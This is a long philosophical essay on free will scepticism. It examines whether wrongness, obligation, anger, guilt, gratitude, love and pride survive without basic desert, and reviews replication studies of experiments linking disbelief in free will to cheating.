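The neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell rejects determinism. His book *Free Agents* (2023) traces evolution from bacteria that swim towards food to animals that can remember, compare options and pursue goals over years. Signals in the brain are noisy, and Mitchell thinks the low-level physical details leave open what will happen next, so that what an animal does depends also on how its brain is organised and on what patterns of activity mean to it. A rabbit runs because certain signals mean "fox", and they mean this because of the rabbit's own history and that of its ancestors. Mitchell doesn't think agency requires freedom from the past, since a person without a past would have no reasons to act on.

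This is a much better description of a rabbit, or a driver, than "faulty unit". The noise's contribution is less clear. Mitchell thinks that if physics determined every detail, the organisation of the brain would have nothing left to determine. List would deny this, and the number-finding program supports his view, because its output depends on how it is organised even though it contains no noise.

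None of the three gives the sceptic much reason to accept basic desert. Steward counts cats as agents, and nobody thinks a cat deserves to suffer for catching a bird. Her argument most challenges sceptics like Robert Sapolsky, who rely on determinism. A hard incompatibilist can say that if acting requires an open future, perhaps the future is open, but people still don't deserve to suffer for what they do.

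## Could any act still be wrong, and could anyone still be obliged to act otherwise?

Hard incompatibilists say that nobody deserves to suffer for doing wrong, which seems to assume that people can do wrong. Some critics think hard incompatibilists are not entitled to that assumption. Calling what the drunk driver did "terrible" could express several judgements, and comparing him with the woman who had the seizure helps to separate them.

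| Judgement | The drunk driver | The woman who had the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Something bad happened | A cyclist has a broken leg | A cyclist has a broken leg |
| Someone acted wrongly | He ought not to have driven | She did nothing wrong |
| Someone has a bad character | He cares too little about other people's safety | Nothing suggests this |
| Someone deserves blame | Yes, on the free-will account | No |

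Giving up basic desert directly removes only the judgement that the man deserves blame. A broken leg is bad whatever caused it. Calling him reckless describes his character, whatever formed it and whatever he deserves. Caruso even argues that doubting free will would help us acquire the virtues we most need to flourish.

Pereboom makes a more modest claim. Morris (2023), in *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?*, quotes him as comparing a person's moral worth, once we give up desert, to the value of a car or a work of art. The comparison understates his position because a car can be unreliable but not unkind, whereas a sceptic can still say that the driver cared too little about strangers.

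### "A shoddy thing to do"

Peter van Inwagen wrote in 1983 that he could not take seriously philosophers who deny moral responsibility. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he recalls one who had written a paper denying it but who, when someone stole some of his books, said, "That was a shoddy thing to do!" Van Inwagen thinks nobody can consistently call an act shoddy while denying that the person who did it was morally responsible.

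But we often criticise an act without thinking that anyone deserves to suffer for it. Parents tell a three-year-old that it was wrong to bite her brother. If we learned that a serial killer had a degenerative brain disease, we might stop blaming him, but we would still think his killings were bad. The philosopher could have meant that the thief had no right to take his books and showed little concern for their owner. If he also felt that the thief deserved to suffer, he was inconsistent, but this would not be a fault in his paper.

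Morris thinks the ordinary idea of wrongness includes desert, and cites John Stuart Mill's remark that we call an act wrong only if we think someone ought to be punished for it. Mill was a utilitarian, so he is an odd source to cite in support of basic desert. Morris also accuses Pereboom of a double standard. Pereboom objects when Manuel Vargas redefines "free will", partly because people who hear the old words will think of the old idea. Yet Pereboom still calls acts wrong while admitting that his idea of morality differs significantly from the ordinary one. The complaint is fair but mainly about words. A sceptic worried about misleading people can say that a theft was wrong and add that the thief does not deserve to suffer for it.

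Susan Wolf went further in 1981, writing that if we denied moral responsibility, we would have to stop thinking about "what ought not to be" and stop thinking that some lives and projects are better than others. The claim about better and worse lives is hard to accept. If one baby has a painful disease and another is healthy, neither baby deserves her condition, but the healthy one is plainly better off. Wolf's claim about what ought not to be is more plausible when it concerns what *people* ought to do, because sceptics face an argument about this that doesn't involve desert.

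### Ought implies can

Kant held that if morality commands us to do something, we must be able to do it. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can", and it leads to trouble if determinism is true:

1. If someone ought to have done something, then they were able to do it.
2. If determinism is true, nobody was ever able to do anything other than what they did.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody ever ought to have done anything other than what they did.
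4. An act is wrong only if the person ought not to have done it.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody has ever acted wrongly.

If this is right, we can regret the cyclist's broken leg, but we can't say that the drunk driver ought to have taken a taxi. The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji accepts that determinism would rule out obligation. According to Morris, Haji also thinks people can be to blame just for doing what they *believe* is wrong. Under determinism, then, the driver might be blameworthy although he did nothing wrong, which is almost the reverse of what sceptics want to say.

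Hard incompatibilists cannot defend the claim that we sometimes ought to have chosen differently just by pointing out that determinism may be false. Morris notes Pereboom's suggestion that even if our choices are partly random, we may still lack the control over them that this claim requires.

The argument would also undermine the sceptics' own proposals. Pereboom and Caruso think states ought to stop justifying punishment by saying that people deserve it. But if nobody ever ought to have acted differently, no judge who passed a cruel sentence ought to have passed a milder one.

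The best support for the first premise comes from thinking about advice, as van Inwagen does in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025). Suppose a man with a couple of hundred dollars in the bank asks a friend where he should take Alison for dinner tonight. The friend recommends a restaurant in Paris, and sticks to this even after agreeing that the man can't take her there. It would be strange to call this the right answer.

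Van Inwagen then imagines that Henry has promised to feed his cat but goes to stay with the President instead, and the cat starves. If this is Henry's fault, there must be something he should have done, such as feeding the cat. So "You should feed the cat" would have been the right advice, and it could be right only if Henry was able to do it. Van Inwagen concludes that if nobody is ever able to act otherwise, nothing is ever anyone's fault. Sceptics may welcome this conclusion, but to reach it by this argument they have to agree that Henry did nothing he shouldn't have done.

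### Obligations we cannot meet

Bruce Waller rejects the first premise, that "ought implies can". He thinks it is an invention of philosophers who already had mistaken ideas about moral responsibility. Some ordinary obligations seem to remain even when we can't meet them. For example, a man who borrows £500 and then loses everything still owes the money.

Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri in 2015, and Vladimir Chituc and colleagues in 2016, tested whether most people accept the principle that "ought" implies "can". They asked participants about cases in which someone could not do what morality seemed to require. Participants tended to say that the person still had the obligation, but their judgements about blame depended heavily on what the person was able to do. This result suits sceptics well, because it suggests that people ordinarily apply different rules to obligation and blame.

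But Miklos Kurthy and colleagues thought the wording of these studies was ambiguous. Morris reports that when they reran Buckwalter and Turri's experiments with clearer questions, the results were completely reversed. Kurthy and colleagues concluded that people largely accept the principle, at least when the person has not caused his own inability.

One of van Inwagen's examples shows why that exception is plausible. A dispatcher sends an ambulance driver to 778 Dowling Street. The driver repeats the address correctly but drives to 78 Downing Street, and the patient dies. He had chosen to take so much methamphetamine that he could not have remembered an unfamiliar address for more than two minutes. Most of us would still hold him responsible for going to the wrong place. Yet this doesn't help a sceptic much, because we hold the mistake against him on the grounds that he could have left the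 drug alone. According to the second premise, he couldn't have done that either if determinism is true.

Because the experiments conflict, Waller cannot rely on common sense. Also, if being unable to do something never cancels an obligation, then perhaps the woman who had the seizure ought to have kept control of her car, which nobody believes. Waller could say that only some kinds of inability cancel obligations, but he would then need to explain why a seizure does and being causally determined to drive drunk does not.

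### What the driver was able to do

Compatibilists explain the difference by saying that the drunk driver could respond to reasons and the woman having a seizure could not. In this everyday sense of "able", she was not able to act differently but he was, even if determinism is true, so the second premise is false.

Van Inwagen, who is not a compatibilist, points out that "could have" is ambiguous. If I tell you that you could have ended my career, I might mean that you nearly did, by speaking carelessly to reporters, or that you had the power to, because you knew about my secret bank account and kept quiet. Determinism implies that nothing else might have happened, given exactly the same past. Compatibilists and their opponents disagree about whether it also takes away people's power to act differently.

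Someone may be unable to do a thing even if he would have done it had he wanted to. Pereboom gives the example of a man who abuses an animal because of an irresistible urge, caused by a psychological condition he could not have prevented. The man would presumably stop if he wanted to enough, but he can't want to enough. Pereboom is strongly inclined to say it is false that the man ought to stop, though he still thinks the abuse is wrong. He therefore has some doubts about step 4 as well. Reasons-responsiveness is a better test of ability, and the drunk driver passes it while the animal abuser does not.

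Morris argues that sceptics can't use this answer. They usually say that if free will requires the ability to do otherwise, it requires being able to do otherwise given exactly the same past. Morris asks why, if a weaker ability is enough for obligation, it isn't also enough for responsibility, as compatibilists have always said it is.

Sceptics can reply, without contradicting themselves, that basic desert requires a kind of control that obligation does not. Professor Plum can respond to reasons in all four of Pereboom's cases, and those who think he does not deserve to suffer for killing White rarely think it was all right for him to kill her. An obligation not to kill gives Plum a reason while he is deciding what to do, whereas desert is supposed to give other people a reason to hurt him afterwards, even if hurting him does no good.

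This seems to me the most promising way for a sceptic to keep obligation, though it has a price.

 The sceptic has to admit that compatibilists are right about what people are able to do, and wrong only about what they deserve.

### Ought as a recommendation

Pereboom instead holds that when we tell someone he ought to do something, we are saying that it would be good and recommending it. The word "can" then means only that, for all we know, he may come to have the motive to do it, and the recommendation might even supply that motive. If a friend sees the driver with his keys in his hand and says "You ought to take a taxi", neither of them knows yet what the driver will do, and hearing this may change his mind.

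Pereboom's account works well for advice about the future, and it lets sceptics recommend that judges stop handing out retributive sentences next year. The account is harder to apply to the past, because by the time the cyclist is in hospital we know that the driver did not take a taxi. Pereboom can say that a taxi would have been better and that the driver should take one next time, but he can't use this "ought" to say that the driver ought to have taken one that night.

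It also seems wrong to make an "ought" depend on uncertainty. Suppose the friend who recommends the Paris restaurant wrongly believes that the man is already in the city and has plenty of money. His advice is reasonable but still not the right answer. Van Inwagen makes a similar point by adding to Henry's story a neurosurgeon who will make Henry visit the President if he decides to stay at home. An adviser who knew about her could not rightly tell Henry to stay and feed the cat. If Henry is unable to stay, the same advice is just as mistaken when it comes from someone who has never heard of her.

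On Pereboom's account, the better we can predict that someone will do wrong, the less we can say that he ought not to. If the friend were certain that the driver would ignore him, he could no longer say that the driver ought to take a taxi. Pereboom can rightly reply that we are hardly ever so certain about other people, but being predictable does not release someone from an obligation.

Even when we are uncertain, a recommendation is not an obligation. If I recommend a novel to you, you do nothing wrong by never reading it. A recommendation not to drive drunk is much more important, because someone's leg or life may depend on it, but the cyclist would say that the driver *owed* it to her not to put her at risk. Pereboom accepts that he uses "ought" to evaluate an action rather than to demand it. In this sense, the driver had a strong reason to take a taxi. A sceptic who wants to say that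 he was also obliged to take one must either use the compatibilist sense of "can" or follow Waller in giving up the principle that "ought" implies "can".

### Regretting a murder

In *The Dilemma of Determinism*, a lecture to Harvard divinity students published in 1884, William James argued that determinism causes trouble even for someone who only wishes that a crime had not happened. He describes a murderer in Brockton who had grown bored with his wife, lured her to a deserted place and shot her four times. As she lay on the ground, she asked whether he had done it on purpose. He said he hadn't, and killed her with a rock.

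The dilemma goes roughly like this:

1. To regret the murder is to judge that something else ought to have happened instead.
2. If determinism is true, the rest of the world made the murder inevitable, so nothing else could have happened instead.
3. So a determinist who regrets the murder must regret the whole world that made it inevitable. James calls this pessimism.
4. A determinist who wants to avoid pessimism must give up regretting the murder, perhaps by supposing that it serves some greater good.

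Giving up regret as a mistake brings its own difficulty, because people were bound to make that mistake, and so the world still contains something that ought not to be there. James considers avoiding this by supposing that the world exists to deepen our understanding of good and evil, which would make both the murder and our horror at it useful. He thinks this view would lead in practice to moral indifference, and mentions a graduate who said from the pulpit that he would be willing to sin like King David if he could repent like him.

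A determinist can reject the third step. If heavy rain floods a village, we can regret the flood without regretting the rain or thinking that events might have turned out otherwise. We mean only that it would have been better if the village had not flooded. Similarly, a determinist who regrets the murder must accept that something earlier would have had to be different for it not to happen. But that earlier thing need not have been bad in itself, and the same past also produced much that she is glad of.

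James anticipated part of this reply. He says in a note that anyone who accepts the universe for its good parts, despite its bad ones, is on his side, because that person has stopped judging the world as a single whole. But determinism doesn't require anyone to judge it that way, so a determinist can agree with James about this and remain a determinist.

Bromhall (2018) reports a harsher criticism by Richard Gale, who thought James was exploiting common-sense intuitions about regret. James did not claim to have a proof. He told his audience that he could only state his conclusions in a personal way and that determinism violated his sense of moral reality.

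James's argument is stronger when it concerns our own actions. He asks what sense it makes to condemn ourselves for going the wrong way unless the right way was also open to us. The drunk driver can wish he had taken a taxi, see that driving was reckless, and resolve never to do it again, and his regret may help him keep that resolution. But if determinism is true, he can't also think that the night might have gone differently even if everything before his decision had been the same. Whether he can still feel guilty without that thought depends on what guilt involves.

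## What would happen to outrage, guilt, gratitude, love and pride?

Many emotions include a thought that can be mistaken. If a dog frightens you and you then notice that it is a china ornament, your heart may keep pounding, but you no longer have any reason to be afraid. Sceptics think some of our feelings about wrongdoing rest on a mistake too. According to Shoemaker, Pereboom holds that resentment, indignation and guilt all include the belief that someone deserves anger just because of what he did. If nobody ever deserves it, these emotions are always mistaken, however natural they are. Hurt, disappointment and sorrow include no such belief, so Pereboom thinks we could rely on them instead.

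### What does an angry person want?

Shoemaker doubts that anger requires a belief about desert, since sulking children can resent their parents without thinking about desert. Pereboom could reply that his argument is about adults. If the cyclist thinks the drunk driver ought to suffer for injuring her, she has a belief about desert, and it may be false.

In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum criticises anger without relying on any view about free will. She thinks anger nearly always includes a wish for payback, and that this wish is misguided. If the cyclist believes the driver's suffering will make up for her own, she is thinking magically, because his pain will not heal her leg. If she feels that he has lowered her status and wants to lower his in return, payback might work, but then she cares too much about status. Nussbaum makes an exception for what she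 calls *Transition-Anger*, in which someone thinks "How outrageous!" and turns at once to what should be done about it.

A retributivist will say Nussbaum has missed a third possibility. The cyclist may want the driver to suffer because he deserves to, without thinking that his suffering will repair anything or raise her status. To rule that out, Nussbaum needs an argument against desert, such as the sceptics'.

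Shoemaker thinks that angry people mainly want acknowledgement, rather than to hurt the person who wronged them. Suppose the cyclist secretly gets the driver sacked. She will probably still feel frustrated unless he learns that she did it and why. Shoemaker concludes that she wants him to see what he did from her side and feel what it was like. Hurting him is one way to make him listen, but she could also shout at him or quietly shut the door on him. On this view, only hurting him would need basic desert to justify it, so a sceptic can still be angry.

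Experiments on revenge give this some support. Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2008) had students play an investment game in which one player urged everyone to cooperate and then cheated. Students who only imagined the game expected that punishing the cheat would make them feel better. Those who punished him felt worse than students who had no chance to, and thought about him more afterwards. But Friederike Funk, Victoria McGeer and Mario Gollwitzer (2014) found that revenge could satisfy people if the offender responded in the right way. Their participants punished someone who had treated them unfairly and then received a message from him. They were most satisfied when the message showed that he understood why they had punished him and had changed his attitude.

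These were small injustices in a laboratory, and a woman with a broken leg may want more than a message. But Pereboom's moral protest also aims at understanding and a change of attitude, and neither requires making the driver suffer for its own sake.

### Sorrow and resolve

According to Pereboom's chapter *Love and Freedom*, when someone wrongs us we can still feel hurt, shocked or disappointed, feel sadness and concern for the wrongdoer, and protest. Caruso (2016), in *Free Will Skepticism and the Question of Creativity*, adds that telling people about these feelings can be as effective as anger and is less likely to intimidate them. When Bob Dylan played an electric guitar at the Newport Folk Festival in 1965, many of his fans felt betrayed. Caruso thinks it was appropriate for them to express hurt and disappointment, but not resentment. This is an easy case for him, since Dylan had not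 wronged anybody.

If the drunk driver is a decent man, hearing that he has hurt and saddened the cyclist may affect him more than being shouted at, because he can't dismiss her as hysterical or shout back. If he doesn't care how she feels, her sorrow won't move him, though he may still worry about what an angry person will do next. Sorrow therefore needs to come with resolve. The cyclist can be sad about what he did and also make sure that he loses his licence.

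The philosopher Shaun Nichols, in *After Incompatibilism* (2007), argues that sadness would be a poor replacement for anger because anger helps keep people cooperating. He appeals to experiments like one by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002), in which groups of four students each received 20 tokens and could put any number into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who put it in. If three students put in everything and the fourth put in nothing, the three ended up with 24 tokens each and the fourth with 44.

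In some rounds, students could then pay to punish one another, and each token they spent cost the other person three. If the three had each spent 4 tokens on punishing the fourth, he would have been left with 8. Many students paid to punish free riders, even though they would never play with the same people again. Contributions rose when students could punish and fell when they couldn't. Students also said that free riders would make them angry.

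A sceptic who wants people to cooperate also has a reason to pay for punishment, so anger may not be essential, but it is unclear whether enough people would pay without it. Anger is also sometimes directed at the wrong people. When Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities, players in some of them often punished people who had been generous, and punishment did little to increase cooperation in those cities.

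Nichols also distinguishes the anger we feel immediately from the anger we still endorse on reflection. The cyclist probably can't help being furious when she learns that the driver was drunk. Six months later, she can ask herself whether to stay angry, and her beliefs about free will might affect her answer. Pereboom, who responds to Nichols's criticisms in *Free Will, Love, and Anger* (2009), has used this distinction. He accepts that we may be unable to prevent immediate anger when people close to us wrong us badly. But he thinks we can often weaken it later, or at least refuse to treat it as a reason to hurt anyone.

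Sommers notes in *The Objective Attitude* that much everyday resentment is about things like a snide review or a car that cuts in front of us. Most people would lose little by letting this kind of resentment go, whether or not they believe in free will.

### Anger on behalf of victims

Defenders of anger usually have worse wrongs in mind. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy argued in 1982 that someone who never resented mistreatment would almost certainly lack self-respect. That seems too strong, because a person can insist on her rights calmly. But other people may then conclude that the injury didn't matter much to her.

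In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), Amia Srinivasan argues that anger about injustice can be *apt*, meaning the right response to what happened, even if it will only make things worse. People in this position have to choose between responding appropriately and looking after their own interests, and she regards having to make this choice as a further injustice. Myisha Cherry's *The Case for Rage* (2021) defends a kind of anger at racism that aims to change things and expresses how much racism's victims matter.

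Both arguments count against telling victims to be sad instead, but less against scepticism about desert. Srinivasan doubts that anger must include a wish for revenge, and the rage Cherry defends aims at change, much as Nussbaum's Transition-Anger does. If anger can be a heated way of recognising a wrong and demanding that it stop, sceptics have reason to reject it only when the angry person also thinks the wrongdoer deserves to suffer.

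Outrage can also benefit the people who express it. In a study by Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016), players could pay to punish someone who had been selfish towards a third person. Other players then entrusted more money to those who had punished, and the punishers did return more. But when players also had the chance to help somebody directly, helping became the main sign of trustworthiness, and punishing mattered much less. A person can be sincerely angry about an injustice even if the tendency to anger exists partly because it impresses others. But the study suggests that a sceptic who gave up outrage could earn the same trust by helping the victim.

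Social media rewards outrage more directly. William Brady and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people and found that users were more likely to express outrage after their earlier outraged posts had attracted likes and shares. In experiments on a simulated version of Twitter, participants also learned to post whichever kind of message earned approval. Brady and colleagues (2023) asked people how outraged they had been when they posted about politics, and found that readers tended to overestimate it. Online outrage is therefore a poor guide to how angry people are. But these findings concern a system that rewards people for sounding angry, and they don't show that an injured cyclist would be better off keeping quiet.

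### Guilt and sorrow

If the drunk driver feels guilty, he probably thinks he deserves to feel bad. Pereboom would have him feel deep sorrow and regret instead, and resolve not to do it again. Sommers makes a similar division within guilt. Part of it is a useful warning that we have done something we would rather not have done. The other part keeps us awake replaying the scene and thinking of everything we should have done differently. Sommers would keep the warning and drop the rest, though he admits the warning might be weaker without the misery.

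But the woman who had the seizure may feel deep sorrow too. Bernard Williams called this *agent-regret*, and his example was a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. He will feel much worse than any bystander, and we would think less of him if he didn't. If sorrow is to replace guilt, the drunk driver's sorrow has to differ from hers. It can, because he also knows that he acted wrongly and cared too little about other people's safety, and sceptics can accept both judgements. In *The Heart & Its Attitudes*, Stephen Darwall classes guilt with resentment and indignation as an attitude of the will, but remorse with love, trust and gratitude as an attitude of the heart. The sorrow that Pereboom proposes in place of guilt looks a lot like remorse.

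A driver who thinks he deserves to feel bad about injuring a cyclist has a reason to put up with the feeling, but one who regards his sorrow only as a warning has no reason to prolong it once he has taken the warning. If he were cheerful within a week, the cyclist might doubt that he had understood what he did to her. A sceptic can answer that people who grieve don't think they deserve to, yet they keep grieving after it is no longer useful because they are sad about the person they have lost. Similarly, a driver who cares about the cyclist will probably be sad for as long as she is limping.

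Guilt seems to improve people's behaviour. June Tangney and colleagues (2014) followed people released from an American jail and found that those more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the first year. However, psychologists usually measure guilt by asking whether people would regret an act and want to make up for it. Pereboom's sorrow would include both, so we can't tell from the study whether the belief in desert adds anything.

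Sommers (2005), in *Free Will Skepticism in Action*, imagines a 13-year-old, Max, who steals from his grandfather's shop. If his mother, a free will sceptic, tells him that everything comes down to luck, he may feel less guilty and steal again. Sommers thinks it might be best to let Max go on believing that he deserves his punishment until he is old enough to understand the whole argument. This is awkward for a sceptic to recommend, because sceptics think that belief is false. Max's mother could avoid deceiving him by saying nothing about luck and making him apologise to his grandfather and pay for what he took.

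### Gratitude

Suppose you drop your wallet in the street and a stranger drives to your house to return it. Sceptics say she doesn't deserve praise for this. But we can be glad of a cool breeze without thinking it deserves anything, and Sommers thinks sceptics can keep this part of gratitude. You can thank the woman warmly because you appreciate what she did, not merely to encourage her to do it again.

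Being glad of a breeze is very different from being grateful to a person. Sommers says that much of the sceptic's appreciation is for the world that produced this woman, but he could have added that her act, unlike the breeze, expressed concern for you. She noticed that a stranger was in trouble and went out of her way to help. Sceptics can recognise this concern because they accept that actions reveal what people are like. They can't say that she has earned your thanks in the basic sense, or that you would be treating her unjustly, in that sense, if you just took the wallet and shut the door, but they could still call this rude and unkind.

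We also have less reason to give up gratitude than resentment. Doubt about what people deserve may be a good reason not to make them suffer, but Shoemaker points out that it is a much weaker reason to withhold praise and thanks, which are pleasant to receive and help sustain valuable relationships. We risk very little by thanking the woman, even if we are unsure whether she deserves it.

### Love and forgiveness

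Some philosophers think love is valuable only if people give it freely. W. S. Anglin wrote that if he learned that his wife's love was the inevitable result of some childhood experience, the relationship would take on a "strange and dark colour". Sommers replies that dogs love us because people have bred them to be affectionate and we have fed them since they were puppies, and that knowing this doesn't bother us. He thinks human love is much richer because people are more complicated than dogs, not because they are responsible for whom they love.

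Sommers, a sceptic about free will, admits that it would be disturbing if someone were hypnotising a woman's husband into loving her. This is consistent with Pereboom's argument about Professor Plum, which depends on manipulation and ordinary causes not differing in any way that affects what Plum deserves. The wife may have other reasons to mind the hypnotist, who has plans of his own and could end the marriage whenever he chose.

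Shabo (2010), in *Incompatibilism and personal relationships*, has a more serious worry about love. He argues, roughly:

1. In a mature love or friendship, we care what the other person thinks and feels about us, and not only about how they will behave.
2. Anyone who cares in this way is liable to take mistreatment personally.
3. We can't reliably take mistreatment personally without sometimes resenting it.
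4. So mature love makes us liable to resentment.

To support the first step, Shabo imagines a woman who doesn't mind whether her partner secretly despises her, as long as his pretence of love is perfect. She may be very attached to him, but this isn't the kind of love most of us hope for. The second step is also plausible. If nothing your husband did could ever hurt you or make you want to know why he did it, you would not seem to care much about his opinion of you.

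The third step is the weakest, as Shabo recognises. Pereboom thinks people could learn to feel hurt and disappointed without feeling resentful. Shabo replies that we have little control over hurt feelings, and that hurt makes resentment harder to avoid. He says this is an empirical question that he hasn't settled, though he thinks his own view is more likely to be right.

Shabo allows that resentment might be unjustified even if he is right that love requires being liable to it, and says we would then be trapped in emotions we ought not to have. Nichols's distinction makes that prospect less bleak. Sommers imagines a sceptic called Jack whose wife has an affair. At first Jack is furious and jealous. After some days of reflection, his hatred begins to fade, though he is still unhappy and may leave her. Jack is clearly liable to resentment, even though he doesn't endorse it, so Shabo can agree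 that he loved his wife. But Sommers also recommends dealing with scheming colleagues by not taking anything they do personally, and if Shabo is right, someone who managed to treat his wife this way would have stopped loving her.

Forgiveness changes more than love does. Philosophers often define it as overcoming resentment for good reasons, but if resentment is never justified, it is hard to see what there is to forgive. Sommers suggests we forgive someone when we decide the act does not reflect what he is really like. This sounds more like excusing him, and people sometimes forgive things that were entirely in character. Pereboom's answer, in *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions*, fits better. He replaces anger with protest, and to forgive someone is to give up protesting against what he did. Once the driver has admitted he was wrong and changed his ways, the cyclist can stop bringing it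 up. But she gives him less than forgivers traditionally do, because on Pereboom's view she never had a right to see him suffer and so can't give it up.

### Pride and credit

If nobody deserves blame, nobody deserves credit either. Philosophers have paid much less attention to this half of the sceptics' conclusion. Telech complains that they have written overwhelmingly about blame and have an impoverished vocabulary for praise.

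Some pride survives easily, since people are often proud of things they did not bring about. Sommers supposes that Cleopatra was proud of her nose. He thinks a sceptic can likewise enjoy being loyal or creative, but should drop the thought "Why can't other people be as good as I am?" Sceptics could also keep trying to do difficult things, since someone who wants to write a great novel can enjoy having written it whether or not she deserves praise.

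Caruso argues that achievement also survives, because to achieve something is to fulfil one's goals through effort. Suppose a pianist has such bad stage fright that he may never be able to perform in public. He doesn't know whether he can overcome it, so he has good reason to try. If he succeeds, he has achieved what he hoped for. Originality survives too, because it depends on how a work compares with earlier ones. Mozart's symphonies contained things that nobody had heard before, even if his genes and his musical father made them inevitable.

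Robert Kane objects that this would leave out true desert for one's achievements. Caruso accepts that it would, and quotes Pereboom's view that an outcome can still be one's achievement, "albeit in a diminished sense". Saul Smilansky counts this diminishment as a serious loss, even though he too denies that anyone has the free will libertarians believe in. Suppose that the drunk driver gives up alcohol, and that it is the hardest thing he has ever done. He would like to think that he deserves some credit for it. If he accepts the sceptics' argument, he has to see his determination as something he was ultimately lucky to have. Smilansky fears that people who really believed this would find it harder to value themselves or to make sacrifices for what is right. (He has also noticed an advantage. Someone who gives to charity while believing that she deserves no praise for it acts, he thinks,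 with greater moral purity.)

In his 2026 book, Caruso replies that we can still speak meaningfully of achievement and creativity while giving up the idea that anyone deserves, in the basic sense, what they get. He argues that belief in free will supports harmful stories about merit and blame, including about why some people are rich and others poor. In his earlier article, he says that people who put their good character down to a loving upbringing are seldom dismayed by this and more often feel fortunate and thankful. He thinks sceptics can feel the same about their successes.

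This works better for a happy childhood than for giving up alcohol. The driver may be thankful for his determination, and his friends can tell him they admire it. But he also has to accept that he deserves no more credit, in the basic sense, than a man who never tried to stop drinking. Many people would find it hard to believe this about themselves, and even harder to say it to him.

Rewards are easier to defend than credit. A sceptic can give the prize to the best violinist because prizes encourage people to practise and because the competition's rules require it. She would deny only that the winner deserves a better life than the losers. Caruso, in *Morality is motivated by getting revenge*, connects this idea of desert with what psychologists call the *belief in a just world*, that people generally get what they deserve. The belief lets successful people feel they have earned their success,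 but it can also lead them to blame poor people for being poor and victims for what happened to them.

In an essay quoted on Econlib, the philosopher Agnes Callard proposes that we treat people's achievements as the justly earned results of their hard work, but incline towards explaining away their failures. There is much to be said for treating our friends this way, and most of us already do. The proposal is harder to believe, because if hard work earns one person her success, another person's laziness would seem to earn him his failure. It would also be difficult to apply where rewards are limited, since a university place earned by one candidate is no longer available to another.

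Sommers makes one exception to his scepticism about desert, the idea that people deserve praise or blame. He can give up that idea when he thinks about Hitler or the man who stole his car, but he would rather keep it when he is watching baseball, because giving it up would take a lot of the fun out of being a fan.

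## How do people behave when they doubt free will?

Sommers was describing what he himself can and can't give up. Psychologists have usually studied how doubting free will affects other people by having them read an argument against free will and then observing how they behave.

*The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) reported the first experiments of this kind. In one, 30 students read an extract from a book by the scientist Francis Crick. Some read that free will is an illusion and that most scientists now recognise this. The rest read a passage about consciousness that did not mention free will. All the students then did 20 sums in their heads. The experimenter told them that a fault in the program would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly. Students who had read that free will is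 an illusion let the answer appear 14 times on average, compared with just under 10 times for the others.

Failing to press a key is a mild sort of cheating, and perhaps the text had only made people listless. So in the second experiment, with 122 students, cheating required an action. Some students spent a minute thinking about each of 15 statements against free will, one of which described people as "biological computers". Others thought about statements in favour of free will, or about facts such as how many countries grow sugar cane. They then tried 15 problems from a university entrance test, at a dollar for each correct answer. The experimenter pretended to remember a meeting and left them to mark their own answers, shred them and take the money. Those who had read the statements against free will took more than the other groups, including two whose answers the experimenter had marked.

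The students shredded their answers, so Vohs and Schooler knew only how much each small group had taken, and one or two people in a group may have done all the cheating. The evidence also looks weaker in a corrected version of the paper, where differences as large as those among the five conditions would arise by chance about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The comparison between the determinism group and everyone else still easily meets that threshold.

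A year later Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported similar results for helping and aggression. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will* (Genschow, 2023) describes the work on helping. In the first study, 64 people read sentences for free will, against it or about something else, and then said how likely they were to help in six situations. Those who had read the sentences against free will were less willing to help. In the second, 52 people heard about a student whose parents had died in a car crash, leaving her to look after her brothers and sisters. People who believed more strongly in free will offered her more hours of help. In a third study, on aggression, people who had read statements against free will served more hot salsa to someone they knew disliked spicy food.

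### Repeating the experiments with more people

In 2015 a large team called the Open Science Collaboration published its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Vohs and Schooler's study, the most widely cited of the 100, failed to replicate. In the repeat, the text changed neither people's belief in free will nor how much they cheated.

Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues then ran five more studies, reported in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020). One of the team, Neil Levy, thinks luck rules out moral responsibility and might prefer to hear that doubting it does no harm. But the team registered their plans for four of the studies in advance, which made it harder to pick convenient results. Three of the studies measured cheating. People took a 15-question test at home with pencil and paper, saw the correct answers and reported their scores, knowing that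 the ten highest scorers would win $10.

| Experiment | People | What it measured | After reading against free will | After reading something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2008 | 30 | Answers revealed, out of 20 | 14.0 | 9.7 |
| Online, Crick's text | 283 | Correct answers claimed, out of 15 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| Online, Crick's text, belief measured last | 268 | Correct answers claimed, out of 15 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
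| Online, 15 statements | 982 | Correct answers claimed, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.1 |

In all three online experiments, people who had read material against free will claimed slightly fewer correct answers than the others, though the differences could easily be due to chance. The first two experiments are weak tests because Crick's text did not change people's belief in free will, so we would not expect it to change their behaviour. The largest experiment is more informative because the statements lowered belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and the people who read them still cheated no more than the others.

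In *Many Labs 5*, Buttrick and colleagues tested whether Crick's prose had been too difficult by giving some of their 621 participants an easier text and a more reliable questionnaire. Neither version changed belief or cheating, and people who doubted free will to begin with were no more likely to cheat than those who believed in it. The results don't rule out a small effect on cheating, at most about a quarter as large as in the original experiment. Vohs and Schooler had already accepted, in a chapter written with two philosophers (Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues, in *Measuring and Manipulating Beliefs and Behaviors Associated with Free Will*), that the link was harder to pin down than they had thought.

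### How far belief moves, and whether behaviour follows

*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) collected 145 such experiments that psychologists had run by 2019, 95 of which had never appeared in a journal or book. Schooler co-wrote the paper.

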